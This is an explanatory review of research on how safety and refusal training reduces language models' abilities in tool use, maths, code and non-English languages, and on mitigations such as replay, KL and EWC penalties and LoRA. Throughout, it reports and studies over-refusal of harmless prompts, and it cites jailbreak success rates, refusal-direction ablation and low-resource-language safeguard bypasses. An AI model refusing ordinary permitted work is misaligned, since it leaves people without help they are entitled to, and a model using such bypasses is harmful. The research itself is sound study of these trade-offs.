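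An agent also has to call tools, such as a search engine, in a format that other software can read. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a small pilot in which researchers trained several models to refuse harmful requests in ordinary text, with no tool calls in the training data. Three of the models then made fewer searches for harmful requests and still searched normally for harmless ones. Others did worse:

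- Llama-3.2-3B made the call for only 80.7% of harmless requests.
- Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped making calls for harmless requests.
- Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated tool-call tokens.

Qwen's output suggests that the skill itself is damaged. The missing calls are harder to interpret, because a model might be refusing the request or might have lost the tendency to use the tool. With only one run per model, the differences between models could also be partly due to chance.

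*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) covers longer tasks with simulated tools. Agents trained for safety and then for helpfulness kept 84% of the safety gain, and their helpfulness rose only slightly. But another language model assigned the helpfulness scores, and a low score may reflect caution rather than lost ability. Neither study included a long software task, such as fixing a bug in a large codebase, so they provide little evidence about how much safety training weakens a coding agent.

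### Why longer answers may be more fragile

A small loss of reliability matters more when a solution has many steps. Suppose that a solution takes 50 independent steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. The chance of a faultless solution is

0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it has a 61% chance of completing a 50-step proof without error. If safety training lowers the reliability of each step to 98%, that chance falls to 36%. For a five-step solution, the same change lowers it only from 95% to 90%. A short coding test could therefore show little sign of damage that makes long proofs fail much more often.

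The percentages are made up for illustration. Real steps aren't independent, and a reasoning model can go back and correct a mistake. Safety training that shortens the reasoning may leave it fewer chances to do so.

If this explanation is right, long programs should suffer as long proofs do, and the LiveCodeBench results fit that. Harder mathematics should also suffer more than easy mathematics, but the evidence for this is mixed. R1-8B lost 16.6 points on MATH-500 and 4.4 on school word problems, while R1-7B lost slightly more on the word problems than on MATH-500.

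A simpler possible explanation for the LiveCodeBench results is that the GPT-3.5 answers taught the models to skip their long reasoning, which hard programming problems need and short functions often don't. Training on SafeChain's long, reasoned answers to the same requests left both LiveCodeBench scores unchanged. Counting the reasoning tokens on each test would help show whether the models reason less or have become less reliable at each step.

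### Answer format and refusal

Tests also differ in what counts as an answer. Sun, Zhang and colleagues measured six abilities before and after SFT followed by DPO, using 10,000 harmful requests with refusals written by GPT-4o mini.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 71.1 | 69.0 | 73.5 | 72.1 |
| GPQA | 22.9 | 26.9 | 34.2 | 31.0 |
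| HHH (choosing the better of two replies) | 86.6 | 84.5 | 88.8 | 88.4 |
| AdvGLUE (language tasks with misleading wording) | 46.3 | 34.5 | 77.6 | 66.9 |
| IFEval | 67.3 | 43.3 | 64.3 | 51.9 |
| SimpleQA | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

Scores changed little on most of the tests with a fixed set of options. They fell much more on IFEval, where models write a reply that meets exact conditions, and on SimpleQA, where they recall a fact without seeing any options. The answer format can't fully explain this difference, because AdvGLUE tasks also have a fixed set of answers and those scores fell by more than ten points.

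SimpleQA scores are particularly hard to interpret because a model gets no credit for declining to answer, and refusal training teaches it to decline. The fall in Qwen's score from 3.3% to 0.5% could mean that the model forgot facts or that it stopped guessing. Comparing the number of wrong answers with the number of unattempted questions would help show which.

Some evidence suggests that different skills need different protection. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues based their gradient projection only on truthfulness examples, Qwen scored 3.17% on SimpleQA, compared with 1.57% after ordinary DPO, but its IFEval score didn't improve. When they used helpfulness examples instead, its HHH score rose by about a point, but it scored only 1.94% on SimpleQA. A single safety update can apparently interfere with one skill much more than another.

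Refusal habits can also spread unevenly. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked Qwen2.5-1.5B during safety training and found that the model's probability of refusing a normal prompt reached about 10% in the early and middle stages. The paper attributes this to similarity between prompts, meaning how strongly a training step on one prompt changes the model's output for another. The more similar a harmless prompt is to the harmful ones in this sense, the more refusal spreads to it.

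A harmless request may resemble a harmful one only in its wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) argues that a model learns to associate refusal with every recurring cue in the refusal data, including harmless ones. If many of the harmful requests began "Give me step-by-step instructions", for example, that phrase could become a trigger. A biology question or a practical request would then be more likely to be refused than an algebra problem. This is a plausible reason for unequal scores, but neither paper's explanation establishes how much of the gap between mathematics and code comes from refusals.

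### The cost of safety in six languages

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) studied whether a model's safety training has greater downsides for people who don't use English. They tested Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They compared each released model with an ablated copy, which had the refusal direction removed from its weights.

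The prompts were harmless questions that sound dangerous, 100 from each of three over-refusal tests, translated by GPT-4o. GPT-5 mini judged which of the two models had given the more helpful reply. For each language,

Safety Cost = how often the judge preferred the ablated copy

Safety Gain = (unsafe replies from the ablated copy) − (unsafe replies from the released model)

Safety Gain is measured on a separate set of harmful prompts, and both of its terms are percentages. A Safety Cost of 50% means the two models were equally helpful. The table shows the cost averaged over the three tests, with Qwen3 in its non-thinking mode.

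| Model | Cost in English | Average cost in the other five | Difference | Difference with replies of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1 | 50.7 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4 | 39.4 | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5 | 36.8 | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4 | 47.1 | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that people using languages other than English consistently lose more helpfulness, but that is clearly true of only two of the four models. Even in those two, the judge found the ablated copy more helpful than the released model less than 50% of the time, on average, in every language. The released model's advantage was smaller outside English.

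The Llama result is hard to compare with the others because much of Llama's safety training evidently survived the ablation. The ablated copy gave unsafe replies to only about a third of the harmful prompts, compared with more than 80% for Gemma's copy. Comparing Llama with its ablated copy therefore measures only part of the safety training's effect.

Yoon and colleagues also describe a "double penalty", in which a language gains less safety and loses more helpfulness. For Gemma and Qwen2.5, Safety Gain in every language was within three points of the English figure, so nearly all of the inequality was in helpfulness.

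Refusals explained most of the loss on the hardest of the three tests. They explained little on the other two, where the judge mostly preferred replies that covered more or gave more practical detail. When Yoon and colleagues switched to 300 ordinary requests, the extra loss outside English disappeared for Qwen2.5 and fell to 6.2 points for Gemma. So the unequal loss comes mainly from how the models handle sensitive questions.

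The ablated copy is the released model with one direction removed, so if safety training had erased some Korean grammar or algebra, both models would lack it. Their similar scores on a general multilingual test therefore don't show that safety training left those abilities intact.

### When a low cost means no protection

A low Safety Cost is good only if the Safety Gain is high. If safety training never took effect in Thai, the released model and the ablated copy would answer alike in that language. The Safety Cost would be about 50%, meaning no loss, and the Safety Gain would be about zero. If the same model had a Safety Cost of 60% in English, Thai speakers would seem better off, although they would have no protection.

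Safety training often fails to carry over from English to other languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., 2026) reviews 50 studies and finds weaker protection in languages with little training data. In a 2023 experiment it cites, harmful requests translated into such languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for languages with plenty of data. The likely causes include uneven pretraining and too few examples of native speakers' preferences.

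Yoon and colleagues use this explanation for Qwen3, which safety training harmed less outside English. Their figures support it only modestly. Qwen3's Safety Gain was 72 points in English and between 65 and 72 in the other languages, so the training clearly took effect in all of them. It could still have had less effect outside English on harmless questions that sound dangerous, which the Safety Gain doesn't measure.

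A second experiment avoids the problems with ablation. Yoon and colleagues trained two models from Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One also received 20,000 more ordinary instructions, and the other 20,000 English safety examples. The safety examples caused a loss of 57.9% in English and of 39.5% to 43.8% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The researchers left out Korean because the small models wrote it so badly.

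English performance probably fell the most because all the safety data was in English. Testing both models on harmful requests in each language would show whether the other four languages also gained less protection.

### Grammar in 101 languages

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) measured competence more directly, using 121,305 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical ending, such as "Many details remain" and "Many details remains". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so refusals can't affect the score.

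The comparison was between pretrained models and the finished versions that developers release, so the difference includes the effects of all post-training, such as training to follow instructions as well as safety training. The developers haven't documented their methods well enough to isolate the effect of safety training.

Guessing earns 50% on this test, so Chen and Jumelet define a normalized tax, the share of above-chance accuracy that a model loses:

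(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 50)

The largest Gemma 3 model's English score fell 3.0 points from 99.2%, a normalized tax of 6%. Its Hebrew score fell 7.9 points from 92.2%, a normalized tax of 19%. The next table groups languages by how much text they have in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages.

| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Tax, Gemma 3 1B | Tax, Gemma 3 27B |
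|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 billion | 7 | 23.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 billion to 100 billion | 38 | 33.6% | 9.3% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 36.9% | 16.1% |
| Up to 10 million | 36 | 35.9% | 20.6% |

The larger model lost less in every group, but languages with plenty of text benefited most. The figures for the last group are uncertain, partly because some of its languages have very few test sentences. The model with 12 billion weights lost 12.0% in this group, and the apparent rise to 20.6% at 27 billion could be due to chance.

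Size doesn't explain the differences between model families. TinyAya, with 3.35 billion weights, had an average tax of 1.4%, while Gemma 4-31B's was 30.9%. That contrast exaggerates the real difference, because the formula is unstable for scores near 50%. A language that improves from 52% to 54% has a tax of −100%, which cancels out a 10% tax in each of ten other languages.

In the seven languages with the most text, where this problem doesn't arise, TinyAya lost 4.4 points and Gemma 4 lost 7.1, or about 9% and 14% of their above-chance accuracy. Across all languages, TinyAya lost 2.1 points and Gemma 4 lost 9.5.

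Gemma 4 may also still have much of the knowledge it appeared to lose. Chen and Jumelet tested the pretrained models on plain text but put the finished models' sentences inside a chat template, so the change of format could have lowered some scores. When they asked Gemma 4 directly which sentence was correct, its accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 82.3%.

The best evidence that scarce training data makes a skill fragile comes from the individual sentence pairs. The pairs that Gemma 4 went from getting right to getting wrong tended to be those on which the pretrained model had only weakly preferred the correct sentence. But even when that preference was equally strong, the odds of this happening were 2.3 to 4.3 times higher in the languages with the least text than in those with the most, depending on the model family. Losses were also greater for rarer grammatical forms. Of the pairs it had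 previously got right, Gemma 4 now got wrong 37.4% of those testing the dual, a form some languages use for exactly two things, compared with 11.7% of those testing the third person.

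## Do replay and penalties on change prevent the loss?

Replay and penalties on change usually reduce the loss of ability, but in many tests they also make the safety training less effective. Replay mixes examples of old skills into the new training. A penalty discourages changes to the original model's weights or outputs.

### Replay as a weighted sum

With replay, training minimizes

L = L_safety + λ · L_old

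where L_safety is the loss on refusals, L_old is the loss on examples of old skills, and λ sets how much the old skills count. In safety-only training λ is zero.

Developers often set λ indirectly, by shuffling the two kinds of examples together. Counting examples can then be misleading, because some are longer than others. Sun, Zhang and colleagues added 10,000 general examples to 10,000 safety examples, but the general examples were much longer. They increased the training text from 4.0 million to 25.2 million tokens, so the safety data made up only 16% of it. They also increased the training time from less than two hours to a little over four.

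### InstructGPT's pretraining mix

OpenAI used replay in InstructGPT in 2022. Its reinforcement learning maximized

average of [ r(x, y) − β · log( π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x) ) ] + γ · average of log π_new(text)

The first part is the reward with its penalty for drift, averaged over the model's replies to users' requests. The second part, replay, rises when the model predicts ordinary pretraining text well. OpenAI set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight times as many pretraining examples as reinforcement-learning replies, which doubled the training time.

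With replay, the largest model scored 59.9 on SQuADv2 instead of 43.7, and 34.3 on French translation instead of 24.2. Its DROP score rose only from 13.1 to 15.2, far below GPT-3's 27.5. All three scores ended up near those of the model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Replay during reinforcement learning therefore seems to have prevented new losses more than it reversed those from the supervised stage, which caused most of the loss on DROP. People liked the model's replies about as much with replay as without it. But InstructGPT's training prioritized helpfulness, so this doesn't show whether replay would weaken refusals.

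Pretraining data covers so many skills that a replay sample may miss some of them. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained OpenLLaMA-3B, whose pretraining data is public, on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They replayed up to four times as much pretraining text as preference data. This was still well under 1% of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens, and they suspect it underrepresented some abilities. Most developers who start from a finished model can't replay its original training data, because that data is rarely public.

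### Mixing general examples with refusals

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* tests replay in refusal training. The researchers trained models on the same 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers, plus between 4,000 and 20,000 examples from OpenOrca, a large set of general tasks answered by OpenAI models. With more general data, the models lost less ability but also gained less safety.

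The table compares safety-only SFT with SFT on the same safety data plus 12,000 OpenOrca examples. Attack success is measured on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts.

| Model | Attack success before | Safety only | With general data | MATH-500 before | Safety only | With general data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1 | 0.1 | 16.3 | 71.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.6 | 0.1 | 14.5 | 74.8 | 59.4 | 65.4 |
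| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 0.1 | 15.3 | 45.8 | 32.6 | 42.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.7 | 0.0 | 29.4 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 14.4 |

On MMLU, every model finished within two points of its starting score or above it. Mathematics scores recovered less reliably, and Qwen2.5-7B regained only one of the eleven points it had lost. This difference makes sense if the general data mainly stopped models from refusing questions or answering in the wrong format, since those problems probably caused much of the MMLU loss.

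The loss of safety also varied between tests. WildJailbreak attacks often worked again, but attack success on two other jailbreak tests stayed below 6% in all four models. A developer who ran only those two tests would think that replay barely reduced safety.

For DPO, adding 12,000 pairs in which people had preferred the more helpful answer raised Llama's MMLU score from 11.8% to 55.0%, but it also raised attack success on WildJailbreak from 6.5% to 21.2%. The original model's rate was 18.3%, so by this measure safety training with the added pairs left the model slightly easier to jailbreak than before.

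*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* also compares three general datasets, which are LIMA (a small collection of carefully chosen answers), UltraChat (a set of generated conversations) and OpenOrca. LIMA gave the largest safety gain and the largest loss of ability. OpenOrca gave the smallest loss of ability, with a smaller safety gain. But the researchers used 10,000 examples each from OpenOrca and UltraChat and only about 1,000 from LIMA, so LIMA's result may reflect the amount of data more than its quality.

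### Why the safety gain shrinks

Dilution explains part of this. The models in these experiments were trained on every refusal as many times as before, but with three general examples for each refusal, refusals made up only about a quarter of the examples in an average step. Where the gradients from refusals and general examples conflict, the general examples can outweigh the refusals.

General examples also teach compliance, the opposite of what the refusal data teaches, because nearly all of them show a request followed by an attempt to fulfil it. The effect was especially strong when Sun, Zhang and colleagues used DPO with UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences for more helpful answers. Without UltraFeedback, DPO raised Llama's safety score on StrongReject from 56.6% to 97.7%. Adding it erased almost all of that gain, leaving the score at 57.3%. The model also recovered most of the score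 it had lost on IFEval, an instruction-following test, rising from 41.2% to 64.5%.

A third problem is mismatched data. Replay is meant to rehearse what the model already does, but answers written by someone else can teach it new habits. After SFT on refusals, Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.2% on GPQA and 57.3% on IFEval. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues added the general data, those scores fell to 23.6% and 53.4%, while the score on SimpleQA, a factual test, rose from 0.8% to 3.5%, about its original level.

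### Choosing and generating replay data

More recent work tries to choose ordinary examples that teach the model when not to refuse. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* extracts the harmless cues in harmful training prompts and builds harmless requests around them. Words such as "inject" and "drop" can sound dangerous but are routine in database programming. Adding Alpaca's generic instructions still left Llama 2 refusing many harmless requests. The paper reports fewer such refusals and better safety with the requests built around cues, even when there were far fewer of them than Alpaca instructions.

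*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* mixes the adversarial prompts one-to-one with harmless prompts worded like attacks. This recovered a meaningful share of the lost compliance in both Llama models, but also raised attack success on WildJailbreak by two to six percentage points. The smaller model still refused too often. Both papers measure refusals, so they don't show whether such prompts would preserve a model's ability in mathematics or code.

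To protect a particular skill, the training mix probably needs to include examples of it. Half of the 10,000 examples in the default mix of *Safety Mid-Training* are general, but only about 600 (6%) are mathematics problems. These are all school word problems from GSM8K, and none resembles a long competition problem. None of the four general datasets is specifically about programming.

When the original data is unavailable, a model can generate a substitute. *GR-SAP* (2026) does this for the reverse problem, keeping a model safe while it learns a user's task. It collects prompts, records the model's answers before the new training begins, and mixes the prompts and answers into the training data. The same procedure could preserve mathematical ability during refusal training if the original model solved a set of problems beforehand. This would avoid the mismatch in wording, but it would also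 train the model on any mistakes in its solutions unless somebody checked them.

Replay can have a similar side effect when it is used for the reverse problem of preserving safety during later fine-tuning. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that replaying too many refusals makes a model refuse more harmless requests. Replay strengthens whatever behavior the examples contain, so it helps only if they contain the right balance.

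Finding that balance by trial and error takes a lot of compute in a large model. *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing* (2026) finds the replay mix on a small model, then uses it for a larger one. It scores each mix on refusals of harmful requests and subtracts a penalty for refusing harmless ones. The paper warns that this can protect only behavior covered by the validation data. The method could therefore protect skills in mathematics and foreign languages only if that data covered them too.

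### Penalizing changes to the weights

The simplest penalty treats every weight alike. If θᵢ* is the original value of weight i, the new loss is

L = L_safety + (λ/2) · Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

A penalty on the weights' total distance from their starting values needs no old data. It penalizes a change of a given size equally for every weight, but old skills are far more sensitive to some weights than to others. LoRA, for instance, often moved the weights further than full fine-tuning did while preserving more ability, so total distance may be the wrong thing to minimize.

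Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, makes some springs stiffer than others:

L = L_safety + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Fᵢ estimates how important weight i is to the old skill. To compute it, the developer runs examples of the old skill through the original model, squares the weight's gradient for each example and averages the squares. Without the squaring, the gradients would roughly cancel out in a well-trained model. Near a minimum, the average of the squares approximates the curvature of the old skill's loss along that weight.

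The difference shows up with just two weights. Suppose a model learns to refuse once its changes to the two weights add up to 1, and it doesn't matter which weight moves. The old skill's loss has a curvature of 100 along the first weight and 1 along the second. Each penalty favors the solution that it charges least for:

| Penalty | Change in first weight | Change in second weight | Rise in old skill's loss |
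|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 12.6 |
| Weighted by importance | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Both models have learned to refuse, but the one trained with EWC has suffered only about 4% as much damage as the other. A stronger equal penalty could also reduce the damage to 0.5, but it would shrink the total change to 0.2, a fifth of what refusing requires.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw this in a small network that learned to read handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. The equal penalty reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the new task properly, while EWC let it learn the new task and still remember the earlier ones. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, repeated the comparison on scrambled and rotated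 digits. EWC again greatly reduced forgetting, though the network learned the new tasks slightly less well.

Classifying digits is very different from learning to refuse requests. Lin and colleagues tested a language model with penalties that applied equally to all weights, based on either the squared or the absolute change in each weight. These penalties reduced the alignment tax, but they also lowered the reward that the training was supposed to raise. Neither they nor Sun, Zhang and colleagues included EWC in their comparisons.

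EWC's advantage could be smaller in a language model for several reasons. Its importance scores depend on the examples used to calculate them, so if those examples are all in English, EWC would leave a weight that matters only for Thai grammar free to change. EWC also penalizes changes to each weight separately, so it would resist changing two important weights together even though the combined change may be harmless. And if a model can learn to refuse only by changing weights it needs for algebra, no choice of penalties can protect algebra without making refusal harder to learn.

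### Penalizing changes to the outputs

A KL penalty penalizes changes in the model's answers rather than changes in its weights, but it is closely related to EWC. For a small change Δ in the weights, the KL divergence is roughly ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the full matrix of importance scores, including those for pairs of weights. EWC uses the same formula but keeps only the scores for single weights.

InstructGPT's reward already included a KL penalty, and OpenAI tested whether strengthening it could replace replay. The researchers turned replay off in a model with 1.3 billion weights and raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to as much as 2.0, a hundred times the usual value. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward fell significantly. Measuring divergence from plain GPT-3 instead of the supervised model made little difference.

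The likely reason is that the penalty applied only to the requests used in training. DROP and SQuADv2 test answering questions about a supplied passage, which accounted for only 2.6% of customers' requests in OpenAI's data. Keeping a model's replies close to the original model's on brainstorming and story writing doesn't necessarily preserve its reading comprehension. Lin and colleagues also found that a larger KL penalty only partly prevented forgetting.

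### The objection about harmful prompts

A KL penalty on harmful prompts opposes the purpose of safety training. If the original model usually complies with a request, staying close to the original means continuing to comply. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the best possible model has a known formula:

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The penalty interferes most on prompts where the original model is least safe. Suppose refusals earn a reward of 1, compliance earns 0, and the original model refuses 10% of the time. If β is 0.5, the best model refuses only 45% of the time, and training it for longer wouldn't help. If β is 0.1, it refuses more than 99.9% of the time, so a weak penalty does little harm here. But for a jailbreak that the original model refuses once in a million tries, the best model with the same β of 0.1 refuses only 2% of the time.

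*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem. When every reply to a prompt is unsafe, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from, so only the extra terms in the objective affect the model. A KL penalty then keeps the model near its original unsafe answers. A second common term, which rewards variety, spreads probability across different unsafe answers. In the paper's experiments with ordinary GRPO, half of the groups of eight replies were entirely unsafe, and on difficult prompts the unsafe replies became more varied during training.

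### Applying the penalty only to ordinary prompts

The obvious reply is to drop the penalty on harmful prompts and keep it on harmless ones. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) adds this kind of penalty to its training against jailbreaks. Leaving out the attack, the penalty for a harmless prompt x is

Σ KL( p_old(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p_new(· | x, y_<t) )

where y is the original model's answer, y_<t is the part before token t, and the sum runs over all the tokens. The penalty covers the probabilities of every possible next token, not only the one in the answer.

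This penalty is in effect a form of replay, since it needs a supply of ordinary prompts. It is better than replaying someone else's answers because it affects the weights only once the refusal data has begun to change the model's behavior on ordinary prompts. The model being trained starts out identical to the original, so the penalty and its gradient are zero at first. The penalty also doesn't teach new wording or reward more compliance than the original model showed.

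Chen, Zhang and colleagues developed Beacon, a method that uses a KL penalty on harmless prompts, and compared it with ordinary GRPO on four reasoning models. They measured reasoning as the average score on AIME 2024, GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA. They measured safety error as the average of the harmful-reply rates on three tests and the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts, so lower is better.

| Model | Reasoning before | GRPO | Beacon | Safety error before | GRPO | Beacon |
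|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5 | 75.7 | 78.0 | 22.6 | 24.9 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.1 | 78.1 | 80.6 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 69.2 | 67.5 | 70.5 | 43.7 | 24.7 | 16.3 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 67.7 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 39.1 | 16.1 | 6.3 |

Beacon made all four models safer without lowering their average reasoning scores. On R1-Distill-8B, ordinary GRPO lowered the reasoning score by more than four points and made the model refuse 25.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts. With Beacon, the model refused 0.4% of them, the same as before training.

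These results show that safety training can make a model much safer even with a KL penalty, but they don't show how much difference the penalty made. Beacon also trains on safe reference answers, discards uninformative replies and uses different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. A penalty for moving away from the original model can at best preserve its abilities, so something else must have raised the Qwen models' reasoning scores.

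López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, show how much the choice of ordinary prompts and answers matters. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. The most thorough version of training on refusals alone made the model refuse 74% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 2%. In other runs, they added harmless prompts with a KL penalty. The model then refused 15.2% of the XSTest prompts when the answers to the added prompts came from an outside dataset, and 5.2% when they were the model's own checked answers.

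So a KL penalty doesn't remove the problem of mismatched answers. It compares the two models only at points along the chosen answer. If that answer is unlike what the model would write, the penalty protects the model's behavior on text it rarely produces and may not protect its behavior on more typical text.

López-Ávila and colleagues also added pairs of similar political prompts, one to refuse and one to answer. On new pairs, refusals of the harmless prompts fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. Limiting the penalty to harmless prompts therefore reduces the conflict without removing it, because a model that stays helpful on one prompt may also comply with a harmful one that looks similar.

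*Every Sample Counts* (2026) reverses the usual arrangement by treating refusal of each unsafe prompt as a constraint and minimizing a KL divergence computed only on harmless instructions paired with helpful answers. Another constraint limits refusals of safe prompts. The developer specifies how reliably the model should refuse instead of guessing a value for λ. However, in early experiments, constraints satisfied in training on one safety dataset failed to generalize, so the researchers switched to a larger dataset and kept only the examples on which all the human labelers agreed.

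## Can the safety update be confined to part of the model?

Replay and penalties discourage harmful changes but still let training change any weight. A stricter approach is to rule some changes out by allowing each matrix only a few directions of change, freezing the weights that reasoning depends on, or removing the part of each training step that would affect chosen skills. In the best experiments, the model became much safer and lost almost no ability. In others, it kept its ability only because it had learned little about safety, or it lost more ability than it would have with ordinary training.

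### How LoRA limits a change

LoRA freezes the original matrix W and trains a correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Here r is the rank, and α is a setting that scales the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 1, B and A together have 8,192 adjustable numbers, or one for every 2,048 weights in W. At rank 16, they have 131,072.

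A rank-1 correction responds to one input pattern, A, and adds one output pattern, B. If A is (3, 4), the correction has no effect on the input (4, −3), because 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 is zero.

LoRA limits how many directions the weights can change in, but not which directions or how far. Nothing in its formula prevents the correction from affecting inputs the model uses for algebra.

### Which corrections are enough?

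Xue and Mirzasoleiman used LoRA to train three DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, on the short refusals in DirectRefusal. They tested each model after every pass through the data, so the results show its reasoning at several levels of safety. In all three cases, LoRA made the model about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept its reasoning scores close to the original model's. The safety tests used plain harmful requests, so they didn't measure resistance to jailbreaks.

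Xue and Mirzasoleiman then looked for the smallest safety update that would work in the 14-billion-parameter model. A rank-1 LoRA update gave the best balance of safety and reasoning on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA. Applying LoRA to the attention layers as well as the MLP layers brought no clear benefit.

Each MLP layer in this model has three matrices. The gate and up projections each turn the hidden state into a longer list of numbers, the layer combines the two lists, and the down projection compresses the result. Training only the up projection worked about as well as training all three matrices, and did better on two coding tests. Training only the down projection worked noticeably worse.

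The choice of layers mattered too. Training the up projection only in layers 17 to 32, out of 48, did as well on AIME and GPQA as training it in every layer, and only slightly worse on code. This changed the whole model along just 16 directions. Training 16 earlier or 16 later layers instead gave a worse balance between safety and ability.

Small differences between these versions may be due to chance. Each version had ten checkpoints, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared only the ones that no other checkpoint beat on both safety and reasoning. Picking the best of ten noisy results makes every version look better than it is, especially on a test with only 30 problems.

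### The cost of surplus rank

Xue and Mirzasoleiman's simple linear model, in which full fine-tuning eventually wipes out the old task, also shows what happens if the rank is too high. Let r* be the number of directions that the new task needs. If LoRA's rank r is at least that large, the loss on the old task at the end of training is at most about

C · (r − r*) / D

where C is the loss of a model that always answers zero, and D is the old task's intrinsic dimension, meaning the stable rank of the weights that solve it.

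Suppose refusing needs one direction and the developer chooses rank 4, which leaves three spare directions. Training can use each spare direction to cancel one direction of the old skill. If that skill is spread evenly over 100 directions, its loss is at most 3% of C, but if it is spread evenly over only six, the loss can reach half of C.

If the rank is too low, the model can't learn the new task. If that task were spread evenly over ten directions, a rank-1 correction would leave at least 90% of its loss. In one set of simulations, the new task had an intrinsic dimension of 1.2. No rank worked for both tasks when the old task's dimension was also 1.2, but a narrow range of ranks worked when it was 15.5, and a wide range when it was 118.5.

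Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that LoRA suits reasoning models because reasoning has many dimensions and refusing has few. To test this, they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, to refuse harmful requests. LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and scores on three language-understanding tests. They suggest that following instructions has fewer dimensions than reasoning, but they didn't measure the dimension for either. The model was also much smaller than the reasoning models, which could explain the result just as well.

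Other experiments with instruction-tuned models don't fully fit the explanation. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* reports that LoRA preserved the abilities of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B very well. Sun, Zhang and colleagues used the same two models and found that LoRA could do more damage than full fine-tuning, as in Llama's collapse on IFEval. The old skills had the same dimensions in both studies, so the difference must come from the safety data, the training settings or the tests.

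### LoRA against full fine-tuning

The most detailed favorable evidence comes from *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, which compares LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same 4,000 jailbreak prompts, with no general data. In the table, attack success is measured on WildJailbreak, and the other scores are percentages correct.

| Model and training | Attack success | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
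|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 40.05 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 80.9 |
| Full SFT | 0.05 | 67.2 | 60.4 | 79.7 |
| LoRA SFT | 7.80 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 81.2 |
| Full DPO | 15.95 | 70.0 | 66.4 | 80.6 |
| LoRA DPO | 29.40 | 70.2 | 71.6 | 81.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 18.30 | 54.5 | 45.8 | 68.6 |
| Full SFT | 0.05 | 9.3 | 32.6 | 66.3 |
| LoRA SFT | 0.45 | 53.5 | 45.6 | 68.4 |
| Full DPO | 6.45 | 11.8 | 45.8 | 67.4 |
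| LoRA DPO | 11.15 | 54.4 | 46.2 | 67.8 |
| Mistral-7B, before | 56.70 | 56.8 | 10.0 | 40.2 |
| Full SFT | 0.00 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 39.0 |
| LoRA SFT | 7.15 | 53.4 | 12.6 | 40.2 |
| Full DPO | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 21.7 |
| LoRA DPO | 40.00 | 55.1 | 11.8 | 38.5 |

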